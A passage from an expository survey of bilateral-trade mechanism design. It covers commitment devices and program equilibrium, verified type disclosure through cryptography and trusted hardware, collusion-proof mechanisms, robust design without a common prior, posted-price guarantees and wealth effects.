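1. Disclose the type to another party only if that party has submitted the agreed device.
2. If everyone has submitted the agreed device, carry out the joint plan.
3. If one party has submitted something else, join the others in punishing it.

When all the devices match, everyone learns everyone's type and can carry out the plan. If one party submits a different device, the others still disclose their types to each other, so they can coordinate the harshest punishment. The deviating party learns nothing about their types, which matters because a party that knew them might find a way around the punishment. The deviating party therefore expects no more than the second condition already guarantees it, so it has no reason to deviate.

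### Avoiding circular conditions

Two devices that each wait for the other to disclose could wait forever. The devices in the theorem avoid this by checking whether the other device is the agreed one, without predicting what it will do. The idea comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's work on *program equilibrium*, in which players choose programs that can read each other's code, and no player would gain by replacing their own program. In his 2004 solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This test is fragile because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their code differs by a single character.

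DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that responds to the other program's behaviour. It builds on a 2019 method by Caspar Oesterheld, in which each program simulates the other and copies its action, but cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. The simulations run inside one another until one stops and cooperates, and each program above it then copies that cooperation. With private types, cooperating means disclosing the type and carrying out the plan. All the simulations share random numbers, so matching programs stop together. The programs have no access to their depth in the simulation, because a program that could detect it could cooperate when simulated and cheat when the outcome was real.

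The unconditional cooperation lets a party gain by deviating, but by at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game. At ε = 0.01, this limit is about 0.02 in the uniform example, or roughly a quarter of the 1/12 that each side gains on average. Lowering ε to 0.001 reduces the limit to 0.002 but makes the programs much slower. The simulations are certain to end only once the event with probability ε occurs at two successive levels, which takes about 10,000 levels on average at ε = 0.01 and a million at ε = 0.001.

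Programs can also look for proofs about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. That result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither side has a private type. Analysing unfamiliar code is harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which such analysis was so unreliable that the most successful programs ignored their opponents' code.

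### Proving a valuation

The folk theorem assumes that a type can be checked. A seller's production cost may appear in invoices, and Mao and colleagues suggest that a buyer could show a rival supplier's quote, which limits what the buyer would pay. But there may be no record of how much someone wants a painting.

Vaccari (2026) proves in *Market tallies* that a certificate can expose false reports only if it rests on information from outside those reports. The certificate can be very small. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have one of three types, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a registry has records of both. The registry adds the two numbers, divides by 3 and announces the remainder as the certificate. The parties then report their types, and the mechanism cancels the trade if the reports give a different remainder. If only one party lies, the remainder always changes, so the liar only loses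 the trade. Outsiders learn little about either type, though with just two parties, each can work out the other's type from its own and the remainder. The check also misses some joint lies. For example, if the true types are 1 and 2 and the parties report 2 and 1, the remainder is the same.

Cryptography can limit disclosure without a public announcement. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) defines a *zero-knowledge proof* as one that convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. If a bank or supplier has signed the underlying document, a buyer could prove that a figure in it lies between 0.5 and 1 without showing the figure. This kind of range proof helps a buyer when the seller sets the price. The proof is only as reliable as the document, which must also determine the buyer's value.

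Without such a document, the proof establishes much less. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) presents a system in which each agent proves that its offers fall within its owner's private price limits. Before bargaining starts, an encrypted computation also tests whether the two sides' limits overlap. A proof takes only 80 milliseconds on a high-end device. But the owners choose the limits themselves. A buyer who values the good at 0.6 can enter a maximum of 0.4, and every proof will still be valid. If the seller's limit is 0.5, the system reports that no deal is possible, and a worthwhile trade is lost. Because owners can still misstate their values, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies.

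The mechanism in *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) has the same limitation. It uses an encrypted computation to set the ransom from the limits that the victim and the attacker report. The encryption keeps those limits private but doesn't verify them, so the payment rule must still give both parties an incentive to report truthfully.

### Proving which program is running

A device is credible only if the code a party shows is the code that will act. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that showing an agent's full code may also expose its private information. They suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other but send out only what their devices permit. If a copy tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents.

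*Trusted execution environments* offer something close to such a box. They are protected areas of a computer chip that keep a program's data hidden from the machine's owner and can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses them to sell inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but after seeing it could use it without paying. In the paper's design, two AI agents examine the idea and bargain inside the hardware, which releases the idea and the payment together if they agree and deletes everything if they don't. Suppose an idea is worth 0.8 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it. The agents split the gain equally, so the investor pays 0.6 for an idea the inventor would otherwise have kept secret.

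The hardware can protect an idea only up to a certain value, because its providers might steal a more valuable one. The inventor can raise this limit by splitting the secret among several providers. If three must collude to recover it, and each breach independently has a 50% chance of detection, then by Stephenson and colleagues' formula the limit is 21 times the penalty that each provider would face. With one provider and the same chance of detection, the limit equals the penalty.

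This arrangement works for inventions because the investor's agent can examine the idea. An ordinary buyer's valuation is harder to verify. An attestation can show that the buyer's agent is following an instruction to pay at most 0.4, but not that the buyer would refuse to pay 0.6. The attestation could be more convincing if a known program calculated the valuation from signed records, such as a factory's orders and costs. The agents also have to respond sensibly to the evidence, but Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, found that a valid attestation made three of ten language models disclose less.

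### Punishment and the choice of a plan

In bilateral trade, the punishment for submitting the wrong device is losing the trade, which also hurts the party that refuses. A seller with a cost of 0.5 would rather accept 0.52 from a buyer with an unexpected device than sell nothing. The threat to refuse works only if the seller cannot override their own device after seeing the buyer's.

The outcome also depends on who commits first. If a seller could publish a binding device before the buyer did, the seller could demand a price just below whatever value the buyer proves, and the buyer would do best to accept. Trade would be efficient, but both sides would want to commit first, and if both made such demands at once, they would not trade.

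Even with simultaneous commitment, the folk theorem allows any price between *c* and *v*. Suppose the buyer's device sets the price a quarter of the way from *c* to *v* and the seller's sets it three quarters of the way. The devices do not match, so the parties lose the sale even though each could prove its type. They need a shared convention, such as splitting the gain equally, or programs that accept several plans. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that separately developed AI systems may be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

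*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes programs that can renegotiate when their demands are incompatible, in a way that leaves each program's owner no worse off. Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player gets at least the payoff from its least preferred efficient outcome, even if they never agree on what is fair. In a dispute over territory, this rules out a war that both sides would find worse than giving up the whole territory. The guarantee helps a buyer and a seller much less, because the least preferred efficient sale for either is at a price equal to its own valuation, which is worth no more to it than not trading.

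## Collusion among participants

A mechanism that makes honesty best for each party acting alone can still reward parties who lie together. In the uniform example with Groves payments, if the buyer reports 1 and the seller reports 0, the buyer pays nothing for the good and the seller receives 1 from the sponsor.

Suppose the good is worth 0.3 to the buyer and 0.8 to the seller. Honest reports would lead to no sale and no payments. The false reports move the good to the buyer, who values it less, yet the buyer gains 0.3 and the seller gains 0.2. If the buyer then returns the good for a share of the seller's money, their combined gain rises to 1. The sponsor pays 1 every time, instead of an average of 1/6 with honest reports.

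The buyer and seller can do this without trusting each other. If the seller reports 0, the buyer gets the good free by reporting any positive value, including 1. If the buyer reports 1, the seller receives 1 for any report below 1, including 0. Honesty is still a dominant strategy because no other report does better, but here lying does equally well.

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, prove that coalitions can manipulate any efficient mechanism with dominant-strategy truthfulness, even if only coalitions of one particular size can form. In their example, three people value a project at −3, 1 and 1, so it should not go ahead. If the two supporters each report 3, the VCG mechanism approves the project and charges them nothing. The lie is risky because, if the opponent had reported −5, each supporter would have paid 2 for a project worth 1 to them. With normally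 distributed valuations, the gain per coalition member shrinks towards zero as the population grows, if the coalition is smaller than roughly the square root of the population.

### Collusion under private information

Colluders may not know each other's types. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, therefore model collusion as a mechanism within the official one. After the parties join the official mechanism, an organiser offers them a *side contract* that specifies what they report and what they pay each other. The organiser wants to maximise their total payoff but doesn't know their types and has no money to add. The side contract must give each party a reason to report truthfully to the organiser, and each must expect to do at least as well as by acting alone.

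In the model, members keep to the side contract even though no court would enforce it, perhaps because they deal with each other repeatedly. A mechanism is *weakly collusion-proof* if the organiser cannot do better than to let the parties report honestly.

In a model with two parties, two possible types for each and independent information, collusion can leave the designer worse off, but only if the mechanism must offer both parties the same terms.

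### Fixing the total payment

*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) extends this result far beyond two types. In the paper's example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job, and the suppliers' costs are independent and uniform on [0,1]. In an auction where the lower bidder does the job and is paid the higher bid, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, they first agree on a winner, the other supplier bids 1, and the buyer pays 1.

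In Che and Kim's alternative, the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the losing supplier, who must then pay the winner's bid to the winner. A supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3, so costs of 0.2 and 0.7 lead to bids of about 0.57 and 0.73. The winner gains 0.37 and the loser 0.10. Because the buyer pays 2/3 whatever the bids are, the suppliers could gain jointly only by lowering the cost of the job, and the auction already gives it to the supplier with the lower cost.

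Che and Kim prove that if types are independent and the parties are risk neutral, a designer can secure any average payoff it could have achieved without collusion. The payments resemble those of the expected-externality mechanism, but they leave the designer with the same payoff in every case. The result holds regardless of who organises the collusion, whose interests it serves, or whether the parties can pass goods among themselves afterwards.

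The same method protects the sponsor in bilateral trade. The sponsor gives the buyer and the seller 1/12 each, whatever they report, and the two trade through the symmetric expected-externality mechanism. Each type expects the same payoff as under Groves payments, so every type joins and every worthwhile sale goes through. But the pair can never collect more than 1/6 from the sponsor.

Sometimes the designer wants an inefficient outcome. Suppose a seller has a good that is worth nothing to them, and two bidders have independent values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The most profitable auction has a minimum price of 0.5 and earns 5/12 on average. In the collusion-proof version, the bidders together pay 5/12 even when neither gets the good, so they would prefer always to take it. That would leave them 1/4 to share on average, which is less than the 1/3 in information rents needed to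 find out which of them values it more. Che and Kim note that this is the same kind of deficit as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, but here the designer creates it deliberately.

The method requires the parties to join before they can collude. Otherwise, two suppliers whose costs both exceed 2/3, which happens one time in nine, would refuse the job together. The parties must also be able to bear losses. With costs of 0.7 and 0.9, the losing supplier receives 0.67 and pays out 0.73. A risk-averse supplier would want compensation for the risk of such a loss. The parties also need a common prior, because honesty is best only on average.

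*Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) finds that even when bidders collude over whether to take part, the seller can do as well as without collusion if at least one bidder stays outside the ring, if there are several rings, or if the best auction would sometimes leave the good unsold.

### Coordinated reports and side bets

Two bidders who coordinate can exploit the designer's side bets. In the earlier example, two buyers have valuations of 2 or 3 that match with probability *q*. If both always report 2, each pays 2 minus a refund. They need not reveal their valuations to each other, and neither gains by breaking the agreement, since each buyer's report affects only the other's payment.

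| *q* | Refund to each buyer if both report 2 | Seller's average revenue if both are honest | Seller's revenue if both report 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 0.51 | 24.5 | 5 | −45 |

A fixed price of 2 would bring in 4 whatever the buyers agreed between themselves.

Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, work out the best mechanism for two people who share a public good and can collude. Their formulas give the following results when each person values a unit at 1 or 2 with equal probability, *x* units cost *x*²/2, and raising 1 in tax elsewhere costs the economy 1.25.

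| Situation | Units if both value it at 2 | Units if one does | Units if neither does | Average gain of a person at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated values, no collusion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent values, with or without collusion | 4 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| Values match 60% of the time, collusion | 4 | 2.73 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| Values match 98% of the time, collusion | 4 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.04 |
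| Values match 98% of the time, colluders can prove their values | 4 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Any correlation is enough to remove the rents when participants cannot collude, but a slight correlation changes almost nothing when they can. The side bets require large penalties and rewards, which would lead two colluding people who are both at 2 to report that one of them is at 1, and a colluding pair with one person at each level to report that both are at 1.

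When the two people's values nearly always match, the designer can again get close to the efficient outcome by providing nothing if their reports differ. A person who reports 2 when the other reports 1 then loses about 96. A pair with different values would like to avoid this loss by both reporting 1. But if the coalition's organiser arranged this, a person with value 2 would have more to gain by telling the organiser that their value is 1, and the organiser has no money to pay people to be honest.

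This defence depends on the colluders not knowing each other's values. If they can prove their values to each other, the designer's best choice is to provide the same amount whenever at least one of them reports a value of 1, and people with a value of 2 keep a large rent. Verified disclosure, which lets a buyer and a seller trade efficiently, also makes it easier to collude against a third party.

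Che and Kim's method almost always fails for two parties with correlated types. With three or more parties, it works for almost all priors, although if there are exactly three, one must have more than two types. The condition is that for some pair of parties, no pattern of reports that one could produce by lying matches any that the other could produce, assuming the rest are honest. With two parties of two types each, the designer has to satisfy 12 equations by choosing 8 payments. Adding a party with three types raises these numbers to 29 equations and 36 payments. The designer can then extract the full surplus even if all the parties collude.

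Smaller coalitions are harder to stop because they can also profit at the expense of the other participants. For independent types, Che and Kim's method still works if the designer can identify two parties who will belong to any coalition, and if the intended outcome can be achieved in a way that, in every case, makes honesty best for everyone and leaves no one with a loss. Those two parties then bear the risk in the payments to everyone else. For correlated types, Huiyi Guo's *Collusion-proof mechanisms for full surplus extraction* (2024) considers coalitions of any size. It shows that under almost every prior, there are valuations for which no standard mechanism can both extract the full surplus and prevent every coalition from affecting the designer's payoff.

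The operator of a mechanism can also collude with participants. On a blockchain, a miner chooses which users' transactions to process and can make private deals with those users. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, prove that when users compete for space, no mechanism with truthful bidding can simultaneously deter lies by users, manipulation by the miner and deals between them.

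### Coalitions in the expected-externality mechanism

The expected-externality mechanism has no sponsor to exploit, but some of the parties can collude against the rest. In the earlier public-goods example, three people each value a project at −3, −1, 1 or 7. Suppose two of them learn that they both value it at 7, and one reports 1 instead. The project still goes ahead whatever the third person reports. The false report raises the expected-externality payment that the liar receives from 2 to 3.25, and the other two each fund half of the increase. The pair therefore gains 0.625 at the third person's expense, which they can share through a side payment.

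A person at 7 acting alone would not tell this lie. It would bring in the same extra 1.25 but lower the chance of the project going ahead from 100% to 62.5%, which costs that person 2.63 on average.

Safronov (2018), in *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation*, removes the opportunity by having each pair of parties compensate each other directly for the effects of their reports, so no outsider has to fund a share of what one party owes another. Safronov's earlier paper, *Efficient Coalition-Proof Full Implementation*, calculates the payments using the Shapley value, which divides a joint effect among the people who caused it by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could be counted. Any group then receives, in total, the expected effect of its combined reports on everyone else. In the example, the project is worth 1 on average to the third person whether the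 pair reports 7 and 7 or 7 and 1, so the pair gains nothing by lying.

An honest party gets the same average payoff as it would if everyone were honest, however the others behave. A colluding group can therefore gain only by raising the total payoff, which is already as large as possible when everyone is honest. The result requires independent types and private values. The guarantee also averages over a party's own possible types, so a party that already knows its type may not want to join.

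Stronger protection against collusion is harder to achieve. Safronov finds that making honesty a dominant strategy for every coalition is generically impossible. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) shows that only voting mechanisms are robust to both beliefs and coalitions.

### Two parties and no outside money

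When the only participants are a buyer and a seller, they can form just one coalition, which contains them both. Huiyi Guo notes in *Coalition-Proof Mechanisms Under Correlated Information* that such a coalition cannot profit by lying when the outcome is efficient. If payments sum to zero, the pair's total gain depends only on who gets the good, and honest reports already give it to whoever values it more. With *v* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the total gain is 0.1, and no joint lie can raise it.

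Inefficient rules do leave the buyer and seller something to gain from colluding. At a fixed price of 0.5, a buyer who values the good at 0.9 could pay a seller whose cost is 0.6 an extra 0.2 to accept, leaving both better off. This kind of collusion harms nobody, since it completes a sale that the rule would have blocked. But the pair can't rely on it to complete every such sale, because the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, and a seller with a cost of 0.4 would also hold out for the extra payment. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to bargaining over that payment too.

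One party can also collude with the operator, who could leak the other party's report. Under the expected-externality mechanism, knowing the seller's report is worth about 0.25 on average to a buyer whose value is 0.6. Averaged over all buyers, it is worth 0.19, more than the average gain from trade.

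## Common priors and mechanisms that do without them

The expected-externality mechanism, side bets and the fees that pay for a Groves mechanism all depend on the common prior. The operator has to know how each party's type is distributed, and the parties have to share that belief. Robert Wilson objected to this assumption in 1987, and *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from that passage. Wilson argued that traders usually know the rules they trade under, but that theorists also assume traders know each other's probability estimates. He expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge", an aim economists now call the *Wilson doctrine*.

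### What a wrong prior does

Suppose the operator in the uniform example calculates the expected-externality payments as before, but costs are not uniform. Either high costs are more common than the operator thinks, with density 0.5 + *c* and an average of 0.58, or low costs are more common, with density 1.5 − *c* and an average of 0.42. The buyer knows the true distribution. The table shows the buyer's best report when sellers are honest.

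| Buyer's value | Operator is right | High costs are more common | Low costs are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 |

A buyer who raises a report of 0.6 by 0.01 pays 0.006 more, because the operator thinks this raises the chance of a sale by one percentage point and that each such sale costs a seller 0.6. If the true density at 0.6 is 1.1, the chance rises by 1.1 points. That is worth 0.0066 to a buyer with a value of 0.6, which is more than the extra payment, so the buyer overstates. If this buyer reported 0.75, they would buy from a seller with a cost of 0.7, even though the seller values the good more. The seller then has a reason to lie too. If buyers report as in the third column, a seller with a cost of 0.5 does best to report about 0.35.

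The budget still balances because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays, but participation can fail. A deposit of 1/12 (about 0.083) was enough to keep every buyer in the mechanism after an early agreement, but if low costs are more common, a buyer with a value of 0 expects to lose 0.125 by staying, and buyers with values below about 0.21 would rather forfeit the deposit.

With Groves payments, the same error hurts the operator instead. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, but if low costs are more common, the average gain from trade is 0.208. The operator pays out that amount on average and collects only 0.167 from fees of 1/12 on each side.

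*Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design* (Daske 2018) studies two parties who may privately like or resent each other, and so care about each other's payoffs. The expected-externality mechanism still works if nobody knows how common such feelings are, but setting the payments requires knowing the distribution of valuations.

### Honesty under every belief

One response is to look for mechanisms that work whatever the parties believe. A party's type must then include its beliefs about the other's valuation, its beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. Bergemann and Morris's *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) examines when a mechanism can make honesty an equilibrium for all such types.

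In many settings, it can do so only if honesty is *ex post incentive compatible*, meaning that each party would still want to be honest after learning the others' true types, provided the others are honest. This is because parties might hold extreme beliefs. For a buyer who is certain that the seller's cost is 0.5, honesty is best on average only if it is best against a cost of 0.5. Another buyer might be certain of a different cost, so honesty has to be best against every possible cost. When each party cares only about its own valuation, ex post incentive compatibility is equivalent to dominant-strategy truthfulness.

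The equivalence holds when nothing restricts the payments, but it can fail when they must balance. In some cases, a mechanism could then achieve more by asking the parties for their beliefs and varying the payments accordingly. It still could not make bilateral trade efficient, voluntary and balanced for all beliefs, because both parties might hold the uniform prior, a case that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers.

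### Why only posted prices remain

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, show that the only dominant-strategy truthful mechanisms for bilateral trade are essentially *posted prices*, meaning fixed prices that either side may refuse. The result assumes that payments balance exactly and that nobody ever loses by taking part.

Dobzinski and Shaulker's *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives the main reason. In a sale, the buyer's payment cannot depend on the buyer's report, because the buyer would otherwise choose the report that secured the sale at the lowest price. The seller receives the same payment, so it cannot depend on the seller's report either. The price therefore has to be fixed before either side reports. If there is no sale, no money can change hands, because whoever paid would lose by taking part.

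The price can be random, provided that the reports do not influence it. A mechanism that completes a sale with probability *v* − *c*, at a price halfway between the two reports, gives each side the same average payoff as a posted price drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the uniform example, the mechanism's average gain is 1/12, half the possible 1/6.

Hernando-Veciana and a co-author (2021) extend the theorem to several goods, for mechanisms without randomness. They also prove a similar result when the mechanism, instead of balancing the budget, must prevent collusion after the parties learn each other's types.

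Other mechanisms become possible if an operator may keep a surplus. For example, the parties could trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2, with the buyer paying *c* + 1/2 and the seller receiving *v* − 1/2. Honesty is a dominant strategy and there is never a deficit. But the total gain, including the operator's share, averages 1/12, less than with the best posted price.

### How much a posted price secures

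At a price of 0.5 in the uniform example, the buyer and the seller each accept half the time, so a quarter of pairs trade. Buyers who accept have an average value of 0.75 and sellers who accept have an average cost of 0.25, so the average gain is 0.5 per sale and 1/8 per pair, which is 75% of the possible 1/6. The best Bayesian mechanism achieves 84%, but only if the prior is right. Under the two other cost distributions in the example above, the price of 0.5 captures 71% of the possible gains when high costs are more common and 78% when low costs are. In both cases, traders still have no reason to lie or to refuse to take part, and the budget still balances.

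McAfee's bound of one half, for a price between the two medians, comes from a more general result. Let *F*(*p*) be the probability that the seller accepts a price *p*, and 1 − *G*(*p*) the probability that the buyer does. The expected gain is then

*F*(*p*) × ∫ (1 − *G*(*t*)) d*t* over prices above *p*, plus (1 − *G*(*p*)) × ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t* over prices below *p*.

The first term is the buyer's expected gain and the second is the seller's. The two integrals add up to at least the total possible gains, which equal the integral of *F*(*t*)(1 − *G*(*t*)) over all prices. A posted price therefore captures a share of the possible gains at least as large as the smaller of the two acceptance probabilities.

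The formula also shows that posted prices capture the smallest share of the possible gains from trade when those gains are small. If values and costs both follow exponential distributions with a mean of 1, the best price captures 74% of possible gains of 0.5. If the mean cost is 10, with the mean value still 1, the best price captures 61% of possible gains of 0.09.

Without McAfee's condition on the medians, a fixed price can't guarantee any constant share of the gains from trade. Fixed prices do better on total welfare, which also counts the value of the good to a seller who keeps it. In *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades*, Liu, Ren and Wang (2023) credit the early progress to Liad Blumrosen and Shahar Dobzinski, who showed that a price at the seller's median guarantees half of the maximum welfare and that a better choice of price guarantees about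 63%.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, settled the question for independent types by showing that the best posted price always secures more than 73.8024% of the maximum welfare, and that some distributions bring it arbitrarily close to that figure. In the hardest cases, the seller's costs vary widely, and the buyer usually has an ordinary value but has a tiny chance of an enormous one. A price high enough for high-cost sellers to accept is then more than the buyer will usually pay. If the price can be random, the same guarantee holds even when whoever sets it knows only one side's distribution.

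Lin and colleagues also calculate the share of the gains from trade that the best price guarantees. That share depends on how large the possible gains are compared with the seller's average valuation of the good.

| Possible gains, as a multiple of the seller's average valuation | Share of gains the best posted price always secures |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | 64% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 26% |

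The share keeps falling slowly towards zero, but the best Bayesian mechanism always secures at least half the gains, so a reliable prior helps a great deal in the worst cases. A prior matters less for total welfare. Dobzinski and Shaulker's 2026 mechanism, which makes honesty a dominant strategy for the seller and the best strategy on average for the buyer, guarantees 74.6% of the maximum welfare. That is less than one percentage point above what the best posted price can guarantee.

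### Choosing a price from past trades

Whoever posts the price still needs some idea of what people will accept, but a rough idea is often enough. In *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021), Kang, Pernice and Vondrák report that when values and costs have the same distribution, setting the price at that distribution's mean achieves at least half the gains from trade, and no other rule for choosing a fixed price guarantees more.

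The average of past valuations can be used as the price when the mean is unknown. In the uniform example, a price *p* yields an expected gain of *p*(1 − *p*)/2. If the price is the average of *n* earlier traders' valuations, the expected gain is 1/8 − 1/(24*n*). This is 50% of the possible gains with one earlier valuation and 72.5% with ten, compared with 75% when the distribution is known. Side bets can require far more data, especially when valuations are nearly independent. Lin and colleagues credit Dütting and colleagues with proving in 2021 that a single sample from the sellers' side is enough for a welfare guarantee in larger markets too.

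Learning is slower if the records show only who accepted which price. By McAfee's formula, the gain at a price of 0.5 depends on how many buyers would also have accepted 0.6 or 0.7 and how many sellers would have accepted 0.4 or 0.3. The operator can learn this only by sometimes posting those prices, which loses some good trades. The data used to set a trader's price should also come from other people. If refusing a fair price today would lower tomorrow's price, a buyer who expects to return has a reason to refuse it, and honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

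### Traders who prepare for the worst

Wolitzky (2016), in *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, finds that giving up the common prior can sometimes make efficient trade possible, whereas the mechanisms discussed so far lose efficiency without it. In this model, each trader knows the average and range of the other's possible valuations, but little else. Each is *ambiguity averse*, meaning here that it judges each report it could make by the worst distribution consistent with what it knows.

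Suppose both averages are 0.5, as in the uniform example. The parties can then use a *reference price* of 0.5, at which they trade if both accept it. If one refuses but *v* is above *c*, they trade at the refusing party's valuation. For example, a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 and a seller with a valuation of 0.6 trade at 0.6, while a buyer at 0.4 and a seller at 0.1 trade at 0.4. Every worthwhile sale goes through, the budget balances and neither party loses.

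A buyer with a value of 0.4 gains nothing by reporting it honestly under this rule. With a uniform prior, this buyer would report 0.2 and expect to gain 0.04. But an ambiguity-averse buyer considers the possibility that the seller's cost is certain to be 0.5. In that case, no report below 0.5 would lead to a sale and a higher report could only lead to a loss, so the buyer has no reason to lie. A buyer with a value above 0.5 faces the same price for any report above 0.5. A report below 0.5 might lower the price, but it would lose a profitable sale if the seller's cost is certain to be 0.5. These buyers therefore gain nothing from lying in the worst case, so they are honest too.

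The reference price works if and only if the average cost is at least as high as the average value. Wolitzky also describes a double auction that works in more cases. If the average cost is 0.5, a buyer who reports 0.9 fears that the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.9, which leaves a 44% chance of a profitable trade. Reporting 0.8 lowers that chance to 37.5%. A buyer with a uniform prior loses almost no expected profit by shading a little, but here even a little shading substantially lowers the perceived chance of trade. When both valuations lie between 0 and 1 and the two averages are equally far from 0.5, Wolitzky's condition allows efficient trade up to an average value of about 0.715 and an average cost of about 0.285. Beyond that, efficient trade is again impossible, because traders are confident enough of a sale to try for a better price.

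Under the reference price, the buyer at 0.4 reports honestly only out of indifference, since a lower report could never leave the buyer worse off and might leave them better off. Wolitzky shows that the double auction can avoid this problem by giving such traders a small share of the gains. But both mechanisms rely on traders focusing on the worst case, and a buyer who is merely unsure about the distribution might still report a lower value.

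Wider uncertainty does not always make efficient trade easier. If traders consider every distribution possible, efficient trade is always achievable, because each trader can fear that no trade will happen. But if they start out certain that trade is worthwhile, a fixed price is efficient, and adding a less favourable prior to the ones they consider can make efficient trade impossible.

### When the parties disagree

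The theorem still holds under ordinary disagreement, where all buyers share one belief about sellers' costs, all sellers share one belief about buyers' values, and both beliefs are publicly known. A buyer's decision depends on the buyer's own value and what the buyer expects of the seller, not on how likely that value was. The same is true of the seller, with cost in place of value. The two beliefs therefore work exactly like a common prior, even if both are wrong. If the ranges of values and costs overlap as the theorem assumes, efficient trade needs a subsidy.

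The size of the subsidy depends on the parties' beliefs. Suppose values and costs are actually uniformly distributed, and a sponsor adds a fixed sum to expected-externality payments calculated from those beliefs.

| What the parties believe | Buyer's density for costs | Seller's density for values | Fixed subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are pessimistic | 2*c* | 2(1 − *v*) | 0.033 |
| Both are right | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
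| Both are optimistic | 2(1 − *c*) | 2*v* | 0.367 |

Optimists expect to trade often, so they have more to gain from a better price and demand larger rents than pessimists, who expect few trades. The sponsor has to know these beliefs, however, and will offer too little if it mistakes optimists for pessimists.

Disagreement about something other than valuations can remove the need for a subsidy. Under the symmetric expected-externality mechanism, the worst-off buyer and seller each expect to lose 1/12. Suppose the two sides disagree about next month's oil price, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of being right. Each then expects to gain 0.084 from an even bet of 0.21, slightly more than the 1/12 loss. If the mechanism includes this bet, every type of buyer and seller expects to gain by joining, every worthwhile sale goes through and the budget balances exactly.

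The bet gives the parties a reason to join only if they cannot make it elsewhere. If they can bet on oil in an ordinary market, they lose nothing by staying out of the mechanism, and the worst-off types refuse to join as before. The bet also creates no wealth, since at least one side is overconfident.

Different priors can also undermine an early agreement. Parties who share a prior would never both vote to replace an efficient mechanism, but parties with different priors might, because each could prefer a less efficient contract that includes a bet it expects to win.

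## Money, wealth effects and budget limits

Nearly every mechanism described so far rewards honesty with payments, which work because utility is quasilinear. If the buyer pays the seller 0.1, the seller gains exactly what the buyer loses, so the total payoff depends only on who gets the good. The parties can choose the efficient owner first and divide the gain separately. A fixed transfer changes how much each side gets but not what anyone wants to report.

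### When money is not worth the same to everyone

Garratt and Pycia give an example in which the good makes money more useful, as a car might for someone who can afford to run it. A person with money *m* has utility *m* without the good and (1 + θ)*m* with it, where θ is the person's type.

Someone with θ = 0.5 and 3 units of money would pay at most 1 for the good. With 6 units, the same person would pay up to 2. If they already owned the good and had 3 units, they would ask for at least 1.5. Who values the good most therefore depends on who owns it and how much money each person has. Fixed transfers also affect behaviour. After a fee of 0.6, the buyer who started with 3 units would pay at most 0.8 for the good instead of 1.

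Economists then use a broader definition of efficiency. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off.

Risk aversion is a separate problem, because it can make lying worthwhile when honesty is best only on average. Suppose a buyer in the uniform example values the good at 0.6 and would pay about 0.22 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 0.5. Under the expected-externality mechanism, this buyer does best to report about 0.66, even if sellers are honest. The buyer's worst outcome is to narrowly miss a trade, because the payment is then high and the buyer gets nothing for it. A higher report makes that outcome less likely. Groves payments avoid this problem because they make honesty best in every case.

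### How wealth effects can make trade efficient

Garratt and Pycia show that these complications can make efficient trade possible. Suppose the buyer and seller in their example each have 1 unit of money and a type between 0 and 1. They hold a fair draw, and the winner gets the good and both units of money.

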